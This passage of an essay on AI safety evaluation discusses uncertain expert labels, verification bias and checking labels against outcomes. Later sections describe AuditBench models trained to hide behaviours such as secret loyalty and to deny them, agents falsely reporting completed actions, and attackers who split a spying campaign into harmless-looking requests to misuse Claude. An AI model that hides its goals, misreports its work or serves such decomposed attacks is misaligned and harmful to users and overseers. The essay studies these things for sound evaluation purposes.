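*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) also tries to account for this problem, and distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Annotation uncertainty arises because the annotators are few and fallible, and more or better annotators would reduce it. Inherent uncertainty remains however many experts look, because the photograph isn't enough to determine the diagnosis.

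They describe each item by its plausibilities, the probabilities of the possible labels given what the experts can see. An item with plausibilities of 95% and 5% is clear, and one with 50% and 50% is inherently ambiguous. Nobody can observe the plausibilities directly, so the researchers infer a range of possible values from the experts' labels.

When each expert picks one label, they use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 100%. Its parameter for label c is

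μ_c = γ·s_c + α,

where s_c is the number of experts who chose c, and α is a small starting count that every label gets. The reliability parameter, γ, sets how far to trust the experts. Setting it to 3 treats each vote as if three experts had cast it.

Suppose two clinicians mark a chatbot's reply as unsafe and a third marks it as borderline. With γ = 1 and α = 1, the parameters are 3 for unsafe, 2 for borderline and 1 for safe. A computer draws many sets of plausibilities from this distribution and counts how often each label is the most plausible. Stutz and colleagues call that share the label's certainty. The highest of the three is the item's annotation certainty:

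| Reliability γ | Unsafe | Borderline | Safe | Annotation certainty if all three had said unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 28% | 8% | 89% |
| 3 | 82% | 17% | under 1% | over 99% |
| 10 | 96% | 4% | under 1% | over 99% |

Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy is the average certainty of the labels the system chose. At γ = 1, an automated judge earns 0.64 of a point on this reply for "unsafe", 0.28 for "borderline" and 0.08 for "safe". Ordinary scoring would give it 1, 0 and 0, so it would not distinguish a judge that agreed with the third clinician from one that agreed with none of them.

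The score depends heavily on γ. Suppose the clinicians are unanimous on 60 of 100 replies and split two to one on the other 40, and a judge always matches the majority. Its ordinary accuracy is 100%, but its adjusted accuracy is 79% at γ = 1, 93% at γ = 3 and 99% at γ = 10. No judge could score higher, because this one always gives the label with the highest certainty. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that the right value of γ is generally unclear, so they report results for a range of values.

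### What changed for the skin classifiers

Stutz and colleagues applied the method to 1,939 test cases. At least three dermatologists had assessed the photographs for each case, and each dermatologist gave a ranked list of conditions from 419 possibilities. The usual procedure gives a first choice a weight of 1, a second choice ½ and a third choice ⅓, splits the weight between tied conditions, and takes the condition with the highest total as the gold label. The researchers replaced this procedure with two statistical models. One was a Dirichlet distribution centred on the usual weights. The other, Plackett–Luce, treated each ranking as a series of draws in which more plausible conditions tend to come first.

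The usual gold label can leave out a dangerous condition that most experts listed. In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. The usual weights give haemangioma 2.83 and melanoma 2.33, so haemangioma becomes the gold label. Two classifiers each suggested three conditions, including haemangioma, so both would get full marks, although one left out melanoma. Under the statistical models, the suggestions from the classifier that left out melanoma included the most plausible condition in only 52% or 70% of draws, compared with at least 99% for the other classifier.

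Annotation certainty was well below 100% for at least a quarter of the cases. Top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which a classifier's three suggestions include the correct condition, fell at lower reliability. Stutz and colleagues wrote that performance could change by "multiple percentage points". At a medium reliability, accuracy varied by up to 4 points between the most and least favourable draws. A 3-point lead of one classifier over another could still be meaningful, since an unfavourable draw may lower both scores.

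The four classifiers ranked differently when the researchers switched from ordinary accuracy to set accuracy, which requires the suggestions to match the two or three most plausible conditions exactly. A developer could therefore choose a different classifier depending on the measure. But set accuracy is also a harder task, with far lower scores, and the researchers had selected the final version of each classifier by its ordinary top-3 accuracy. The change in ranking is therefore weak evidence that uncertain labels alone would change the developer's choice.

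The results for dangerous conditions matter more for safety benchmarks. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk made the labels more certain on average, but many cases still had support for more than one risk level. Accuracy on high-risk cases therefore depends on a disputed decision about which cases count as high-risk. High-risk cases also had fewer annotators on average than low-risk ones, even though their annotators named more distinct conditions.

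Two dermatologists later discussed some of the least certain cases with the researchers. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to annotators' mistakes. Stutz and colleagues count disagreement from missing information or inconclusive images as inherent uncertainty, but it is inherent only to the information the annotators had, and a biopsy or a better photograph might resolve some of it.

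### Agreement with the next reader

Annotation certainty can be high even when experts disagree. If 600 of 1,000 clinicians call a reply unsafe, "unsafe" is almost certainly the most plausible label, but the next clinician has only about a 60% chance of choosing it. Another way to score a system is to estimate how often the next clinician would agree with it. In the three-clinician example with γ = 1, the next clinician has a 3/6, or 50%, chance of saying "unsafe".

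*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) applies this idea to NuCLS, the dataset of breast-cancer cell nuclei. Five readers marked nuclei without an algorithm's suggestions and later with them. Olayinka compared their marks at 1,144 locations with the fixed output of HoVer-Net, a different algorithm from the one that made the suggestions.

Average agreement with HoVer-Net was 0.5466 without suggestions and 0.5473 with them. Yet in 1,018 (19.62%) of the 5,188 cases where a reader assessed the same location both with and without suggestions, the reader switched between agreeing and disagreeing with HoVer-Net. The changes almost cancelled out, with 515 in one direction and 503 in the other. Some readers may have changed their minds because of the suggestions, and others might have done so on any second reading. The study can't separate these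 explanations because it didn't randomise the order or compare repeat readings under the same condition.

Olayinka then estimated agreement with a future reader who resembles the five, using several sets of assumptions:

| Analysis | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.547 | 0.547 |
| Model of the readers alone | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| Model in which readers and HoVer-Net find the same nuclei hard | 0.579 | 0.579 |
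| Same model, leaving out one of the five slides at a time | 0.499–0.646 | 0.506–0.640 |
| Readers-only model with an added link between readers' and HoVer-Net's answers | 0.420–0.629 | 0.409–0.639 |

The estimated difference between the two conditions never exceeded about 1.1 percentage points, while the level of agreement ranged from 0.409 to 0.646. As with judges scored against imperfect labels, the comparison was more stable than the scores. But in simulations where the link between the AI's and the readers' answers differed between conditions, the estimated difference was wrong by more than 2 points, and the 95% intervals from both main models never contained the true value.

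Agreement with readers also measures quality poorly without a baseline. The readers marked a nucleus in 83% of their readings, so a program that marked every location would have agreed with them 83% of the time, far more often than HoVer-Net did. A safety benchmark that reports agreement with the next clinician should also report the score of a judge that always gives the most common label.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

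Researchers who study toxic comments faced this problem earlier. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes disagreement deconvolution, a method Gordon and colleagues published in 2021. It estimates how well a classifier performs after accounting for variation between annotators, and compares the drop in performance with that of an ideal system. If three of five annotators call a comment harmless and two call it hateful, even a classifier that always matches the majority disagrees with two of the five. Stutz and colleagues point out that the method covers only yes-or-no labels. They say the same of *Discrepancy Ratio*, in which Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues asked how to evaluate models when experts disagree about medical images.

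Stutz and colleagues also applied their method to comments from Wikipedia discussions, each with about ten ratings. By majority vote, only about 1% of the comments were toxic, and annotation certainty was low for roughly half of those. Even ten ratings per item may therefore leave many labels in the rare, harmful class uncertain.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines cases where one rater considers several ratings correct, which it calls rating indeterminacy. According to the paper, the methods researchers use to collect ratings, combine them and measure agreement can all change which automated judge looks best. The judge selected using common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected using a method that allows for indeterminacy.

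In a hypothetical example, clinicians rate 100 replies, and on 20 of them every clinician considers both "safe" and "borderline" defensible. The form accepts only one answer, and most pick "borderline" to be cautious.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 replies with one defensible rating | 76 | 68 |
| Rating given to the other 20 | Safe | Borderline |
| Accuracy if clinicians must pick one rating | 76% | 88% |
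| Accuracy if clinicians may mark every defensible rating | 96% | 88% |

Judge B scores higher on the single-answer form because it shares the clinicians' habit on 20 replies where both judges gave an acceptable answer. Judge A is better on the replies where a judge can be wrong. Letting clinicians mark several ratings would correct the ranking, but adding more clinicians who use the same form would not, because they would probably have the same habit.

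### Objections and replies

A company deciding whether to release a model needs a yes-or-no answer, which a distribution of expert labels doesn't provide. Suppose three clinicians label 1,000 replies. All three call 10 of them unsafe, two call another 20 unsafe, and only one calls another 50 unsafe. The unsafe rate is 1% if the rule requires unanimity, 3% by majority vote, 4% if each vote counts as a third of a reply, and 8% if one vote is enough. A company that allows at most 5% would release the model under the first three rules but not the fourth.

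Defenders of distributions reply that single labels also require this choice but make it harder to see. A company can choose its rule before the test and still publish the votes. Researchers can also use the spread of opinion directly to set a cut-off. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, had a skin classifier return a list of conditions designed to include the right one 72% of the time. When they set the cut-off using voted labels, coverage of the experts' own labels fell 10% short of the target on average. Using labels drawn from the experts' distribution removed the shortfall. The reply is partly successful, but somebody still has to decide how many dissenting experts should be enough to stop a release.

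Critics also object that a spread of labels mixes mistakes with reasoned disagreement. In the three-clinician example, the third clinician may have considered the reply borderline or may have missed the user's last message. A judge that labels the reply "borderline" scores 0.28 either way. Stutz and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate the two, and that unclear instructions can also lower annotation certainty. The majority can also be mistaken, which is at least as serious a problem. If one clinician in ten recognises a coded reference to self-harm and the other nine miss it, the correct label gets a tenth of the votes.

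Developers should correct experts' slips and share overlooked facts before counting the labels. The distribution would then mostly reflect considered disagreement, though some errors may remain. For plain facts, developers should check the answer and record one label.

Three experts are also too few to estimate a distribution, as shown by the interval of 1% to 91% for the share of psychiatrists who insist on an AI reminder. An adjudicator's label doesn't solve this, because Elangovan and colleagues would count it as one more expert's opinion.

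This objection is much stronger for a single reply than for a whole benchmark, because random errors partly cancel out across many items. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly drawn annotation per item corrected a model's confidence about as well as the full distribution did. Two of their four datasets had real annotations from many people, and the other two, both of skin images, had synthetic ones.

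But errors cancel only if different items get different experts. If the same three strict clinicians label every reply, their strictness affects the whole benchmark. A developer who can collect 3,000 labels for 1,000 replies would learn more about the profession from 30 clinicians who label 100 replies each than from three who label all 1,000.

Developers can also ask each expert for probabilities. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, two specialists listed up to three diagnoses per case with probabilities totaling 100%, and the researchers averaged them into one reference distribution. This gets more information from a small panel, but the average can hide disagreement that is visible in the individual answers. For example, two specialists who each consider a diagnosis 50% likely produce the same average as one who is certain of it and one who rules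 it out.

The hardest objection to answer is that the choice of experts determines the answer. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a study in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged comments to be more toxic than a control group did. The 2022 survey cites another in which amateurs were more likely than experts to label text as toxic. Suppose 60% of crisis-line workers and 20% of psychiatrists would call a certain reply unsafe. On a panel with equal numbers of each, about 40% would call it unsafe, but with four psychiatrists for every crisis-line worker, 28% would. Collecting more labels would make either figure more precise but would not show which mix is right.

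A majority vote has the same weakness. Both panels would usually vote "safe" on this reply, so the benchmark would no longer show the difference between the professions. Recording each rater's profession with their label lets a user see the difference and recalculate the result for another mix of professions. This doesn't justify any particular mix, and choosing one still means deciding whose judgement should count.

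### What a benchmark would publish

The basic record has one row per expert per item, with the label, a coded identifier for the expert, and any reason or probability the expert gave. Users can then see whether one expert was unusually strict and recalculate scores if the developers later correct an item. Labels from before and after adjudication belong in separate columns.

A missing label needs its own code. In NuCLS, readers sometimes skipped an entire area of a slide, and Olayinka treated those readings as missing. Counting them as "no nucleus" would have recorded disagreement where a reader had only skipped the area. Similarly, if a clinician runs out of time before judging a reply, the label should be coded as missing rather than "safe."

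The reported rater attributes should include anything that could plausibly affect the labels, such as profession, experience, training in the rubric and, where relevant, demographic background, which DICES records for its crowd of raters. Members of a small panel may be easy to identify from these details, so developers may have to publish broader categories. Olayinka also recommends stating which population of readers the result is meant to represent and whether an AI system influenced the labelling.

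Developers should report a model's score against the majority label, its score when one expert's "unsafe" is enough to label an item unsafe, its average agreement with individual experts, and separate scores for unanimous and divided items. If they report uncertainty-adjusted accuracy, they should give it for several values of γ. If they will use one of these scores to decide whether to release a model, they should name that score and its threshold before running the test.

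## Checking expert labels against outcomes

Publishing every expert's label shows how experts disagree, but not which of them are right. To find that out, researchers need evidence independent of anyone's reading of the item. In medical imaging, this can be a tissue sample, a better scan or the patient's later health.

### Fifteen radiologists and a heart scan

An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan that measures the heart's walls and chambers. In *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays*, Bhave, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) paired 71,589 chest X-rays with echocardiograms taken within a year of the X-ray. They used the echocardiogram measurements to label patients whose left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, had severely thickened walls or was too wide.

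Fifteen radiologists read 408 X-rays, half from this collection and half from a second hospital. Of these, 136 came from patients with one of these conditions. The radiologists' combined vote had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 73%, so it correctly flagged about 90 of the 136 abnormal hearts and wrongly flagged about 73 of the other 272. If a developer had no echocardiograms and used this vote as the gold label, a test that matched the echocardiogram results perfectly would appear to have a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 81%.

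Some of this gap comes from the radiologists judging something somewhat different from what the scan measured, rather than from misreading. They marked whether the heart looked enlarged, as they would in ordinary practice, but a heart's walls can thicken without its outline growing much. Bhave and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by telling the radiologists which conditions mattered and leaving out patients with two other causes of an enlarged heart, but this did not remove the difference. The same mismatch would arise if clinicians marked whether a chatbot's reply follows a rubric and researchers later scored those labels against what happened to users.

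The echocardiogram labels have weaknesses too. Different readers get different measurements from the same echocardiogram, and the study includes only patients whose doctors had ordered one, usually because they suspected heart trouble.

### How long to wait for the outcome

A cancer that radiologists miss on a mammogram may be found later, so researchers follow the screened women for a set period and count any breast cancer diagnosed in that time. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) varied the length of this period using Swedish screening data. The last column below is a rough calculation that assumes the number of detected cancers stays the same.

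| Follow-up | Radiologists' sensitivity | Cancers counted for every 93 detected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% | 100 |
| 24 months | 73% | 127 |
| 36 months | 54% | 172 |
| 48 months | 33% | 282 |

The radiologists' specificity is 93% in every row. Their sensitivity falls because longer follow-up adds cancers that they did not detect.

Short follow-up favours the radiologists because their decisions lead to most of the early diagnoses. A woman they recall has further tests soon, while a woman they don't recall may have none until she develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. If AI software flags a cancer that the radiologists missed, and nobody diagnoses it within the follow-up period, the flag counts as a false alarm. The three AI systems in the study did worse than the radiologists with 12 or 24 months of follow-up and about as well with 36.

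Schurz and colleagues recommend 36 months as the shortest follow-up period that avoids favouring the radiologists. Their main evidence is that the AI systems and the radiologists perform about equally at that point, but this assumes that an unbiased comparison would be a tie. Longer follow-up also counts tumours that were invisible or did not yet exist at the time of the mammogram. The right period depends on how fast the disease grows. Chatbot harms also develop at different speeds. A crisis may follow a conversation within hours, while an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot could take months.

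### Errors that experts and software share

Experts and software can also fail on the same items. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five kinds of image classifier on a public collection of magnified skin photographs. All five misclassified the same 823 images, whereas they would have shared no more than about three errors by chance. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 difficult images and 80 that every classifier had got right.

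The dermatologists' diagnoses matched the labels 66.2% of the time on the 80 easier images and 29.6% on the difficult ones. The difficult images included 58 melanomas. By majority, the dermatologists recognised 31 of these and called 18 ordinary moles. If their majority diagnosis had been the gold label, a classifier that made the same 18 mistakes would have been marked correct on all of them.

Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, because selecting images that every classifier "got wrong" also selects mislabelled ones. Cino and colleagues traced the source of the label for 254 of the difficult images, and tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those, so many of the shared errors are probably real. Poor image quality explains some of them. The dermatologists found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose, and more discussion would not have made a melanoma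 visible in those.

Few dental AI studies have an outside check like this. Alkhattab and Bokhary found that 33 of the 44 studies they reviewed took their labels from a reading of the same image given to the software, and they could not determine the source for one more. Only six had an independent reference suited to detecting disease: tissue in one study and a three-dimensional scan in the other five. Two more used treatment results from years later, which test whether software can predict recovery rather than whether it can find a lesion.

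This is different from incorporation bias, because the reviewers found no study in which the software's output had influenced the labels. The dentist and the software both miss a lesion that the X-ray doesn't show, even if the software's output is hidden from the dentist. Similarly, when the user in the opening example says that they are safe tonight, neither a clinician nor an automated judge reading the same transcript can tell whether it's true.

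Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate what a reported sensitivity would mean if the software responded only to whatever a dentist would have labelled as disease:

sensitivity to disease = Se_AI × Se_D + (1 − Sp_AI)(1 − Se_D)

Here Se_AI and Sp_AI are the software's sensitivity and specificity against the dentist's labels, and Se_D is the dentist's own sensitivity to the disease. With values of 90%, 98% and 27%, the software would find 26% of diseased teeth. This is a scenario, not a corrected estimate, because real software may find more or fewer of the lesions that dentists miss than the formula assumes.

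The sensitivity of the commercial platform described earlier was far higher when measured against readers of the same images than against three-dimensional scans. The reference standard may not explain the whole gap, because the higher figure comes from only 60 teeth and the lower from 339 teeth in a different group of patients.

They also accept same-image labels when the claim is only about what a reader can see in the image. By the same reasoning, a panel's vote is a suitable reference for whether clinicians would call a reply unsafe, but it is not enough to show that the reply harms users.

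### Verification bias

Outcome data can mislead when researchers have them for only some cases. Doctors rarely biopsy patients who look healthy, so patients who test positive are much more likely to have a biopsy than patients who test negative. Calculating the test's accuracy from only the biopsied patients therefore gives the wrong answer. This error is called verification bias.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Doctors biopsy 90% of the patients with a positive result and 10% of those with a negative one:

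| Test result | Ill | Healthy | Ill and biopsied | Healthy and biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 72 | 81 |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 2 | 81 |

Of the 74 ill patients who had a biopsy, 72 had tested positive, so the sensitivity appears to be 97%. Of the 162 healthy patients who had a biopsy, 81 had tested negative, so the specificity appears to be 50%. The test's true sensitivity is far lower than this, and its true specificity is far higher.

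Begg and Greenes published the usual correction in 1983. It takes the share of ill patients among the biopsied in each group and applies it to everyone with the same test result:

sensitivity = P(+) × P(ill | +, biopsied) / [P(+) × P(ill | +, biopsied) + P(−) × P(ill | −, biopsied)]

Of the 153 biopsied positives, 72 (47%) are ill, which implies 80 ill patients among all 170 positives. Of the 83 biopsied negatives, 2 (2.4%) are ill, which implies 20 ill patients among all 830 negatives. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 80 out of 100, and the same method gives the true specificity of 90%.

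The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the decision to biopsy has nothing to do with whether the patient is ill. Doctors often break this assumption for good reasons. Suppose they still biopsy 83 patients with negative results but choose those with worrying symptoms, and so find 8 of the 20 missed illnesses instead of 2. The correction now gives an estimate of 80 ill patients among the 830 negatives and a sensitivity of 50%. The uncorrected figure of 90% is closer to the true 80%.

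Chance can also distort the estimate when there are few missed cases. Even if doctors choose the 83 patients at random, there is about a 12% chance that they choose none of the 20 missed patients, which makes the corrected sensitivity 100%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* identifies this weakness by simulating tests with few false negatives.

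Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed a prostate screening study in which 403 men each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test. Doctors advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive, and 166 men had one. Adjusting for the bias from verifying only some of the men's results raised the MRI scan's specificity from 50.7% to 78.9% but barely changed its sensitivity, from 87.5% to 87.9%.

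The sensitivity estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on one man's biopsy. All three tests were negative for 220 of the men who had no biopsy. Only one man with three negative tests had a biopsy, and that was because separate software had spotted a suspicious area. Based only on his result, the correction puts the number of significant cancers among the 220 at zero. If five of them had significant cancer, the MRI scan's sensitivity would be about 69%. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to verify a random sample of people with negative results.

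The correction can also lower measured sensitivity. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of needle samples for diagnosing breast cancer, it reduced sensitivity from 97% to 86% and left specificity almost unchanged.

### Behaviour that trainers have planted

A biopsy is useful because it detects something that exists regardless of what the readers think. In safety evaluation, the nearest equivalent is a behaviour that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

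An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations when the agent used only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% when it also used the most effective extra tool, which generates many varied openings for the model to continue. These results are for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and current models may do better.

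The results also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the same tool, the agent succeeded in up to 86.6% of investigations when the models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less when the models had learned it from example conversations. An auditor's score on planted behaviours may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it finds behaviours that arise unintentionally in training.

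Planting a behaviour in a model can settle a dispute between auditors about whether the model has a hidden loyalty, because the trainers know what they taught it. Auditors could still disagree about whether a particular reply is an example of the behaviour, since even a model trained to flatter gives some ordinary compliments. Scoring still involves judgement too, because Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to decide whether a guess matched the planted behaviour. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rate is a kind of sensitivity, meaning how often a behaviour is detected when it is present. Measuring false alarms would require models with nothing planted.

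Planting a behaviour in a model also doesn't show that the behaviour is harmful. The researchers chose the 14 behaviours because they considered them concerning. Someone who thinks opposition to AI regulation is a legitimate opinion could accept every result and still object to calling a model unsafe for expressing it.

### Actions with a checkable end state

When an AI agent acts on a computer system, researchers can inspect the system afterwards. In tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, an agent may tell a customer that it has cancelled a booking, and the database shows whether it did. The benchmark compares the final database with the one correct handling should have produced. This comparison settles disputes about plain facts, such as whether the agent changed the wrong booking or reported work it hadn't done.

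The final state of the database doesn't record everything that matters. An agent that cancels a booking without the customer's agreement can leave the same database as one that asked first, and reading out another customer's address doesn't change the database at all. An agent that breaks a rule and then fully repairs the damage also leaves no trace there. The tau2-bench annotators had to agree on how to handle that case.

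Someone must also decide which final state is correct. If experts disagree about whether the policy allows a refund, comparing the database with the developer's expected version only shows whether the result matches the developer's reading of the policy.

### Trials of what people can do with AI

Experts often disagree about whether a model's answers would help someone do something dangerous. A controlled trial can test this by giving some people the model and others only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to these two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model how a virus can be built from its genetic sequence. Assessors judged their success without knowing who had used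 AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the 95% interval for the effect is very wide, ranging from about a quarter of the completion rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. People with AI did somewhat better on growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and tended to get further through each task even when they didn't finish.

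Forecasters had predicted the trial's results, so it also tested expert opinion directly. The median forecast was success rates of 12% in the internet group and 27% in the AI group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closer to the results than specialists in biosecurity or virology. A panel of those specialists would probably have overestimated how much the models helped.

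In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, access to language models raised novices' accuracy on written, computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A benchmark label such as "gives dangerous help" therefore needs to specify whether it means help with answering questions or with doing the work.

Even a laboratory outcome needs careful labelling. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined one task in which participants had to choose materials before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, and the models had often given bad advice. Only 29 had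 used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41% instead of 21%.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is not evidence that current models are safe. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that companies released four new frontier models during the trial. It also warns that the trial covered only one kind of threat and may understate what people can achieve once they learn to use a model well.

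A trial of this kind can show whether access to a model raises a group's success rate on a defined task. It can't label individual replies or determine how large an increase is acceptable. Suppose a later trial found that AI raised completion from 6% to 10%. Two experts could accept that figure and still disagree about releasing the model, because one gives more weight to a small chance of catastrophe and the other to the benefits for legitimate research. Ethics also limits what researchers can test. They can use harmless stand-ins for dangerous laboratory work, but they can't give suicidal users replies they expect to be harmful.

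### Following up real incidents

Investigations of real incidents cover harms that nobody could ethically produce in a trial. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had traced a spying campaign in which attackers used its model Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers had divided the work into small requests that looked harmless and had claimed to be testing security for a legitimate firm.

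An expert who labelled those requests one at a time might reasonably have marked many of them safe. The investigation established that they were part of an attack, but not whether the attackers would have succeeded without Claude, or how to label the same request from a real security tester. A benchmark that marked every answer to such requests unsafe would penalise models for helping defenders.

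Incident records also have severe verification bias. If the patients in the biopsy example were user accounts and the biopsies were investigations, a monitor that catches 80% of misuse would appear to catch 97%. The Begg–Greenes correction would probably not fix this, because companies tend to investigate an unflagged account when a victim complains or the police call, so misuse is much more common among the unflagged accounts they investigate than among the rest. A company can avoid the problem by also investigating a random sample of unflagged accounts, though misuse may be so rare that the sample contains none.

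For a conversation like the opening example, follow-up could show whether the user later sought help. One bad outcome would not prove that the reply was bad, since some people come to harm after excellent care. Researchers would need to compare many similar users who received different replies. Even a clear result might leave the clinicians divided. Suppose users who were reminded that the chatbot is an AI sought help as often as those who weren't. A clinician who wanted the reminder because it might prompt people to seek help should reconsider, but one who thinks users are entitled to it would have no reason to.
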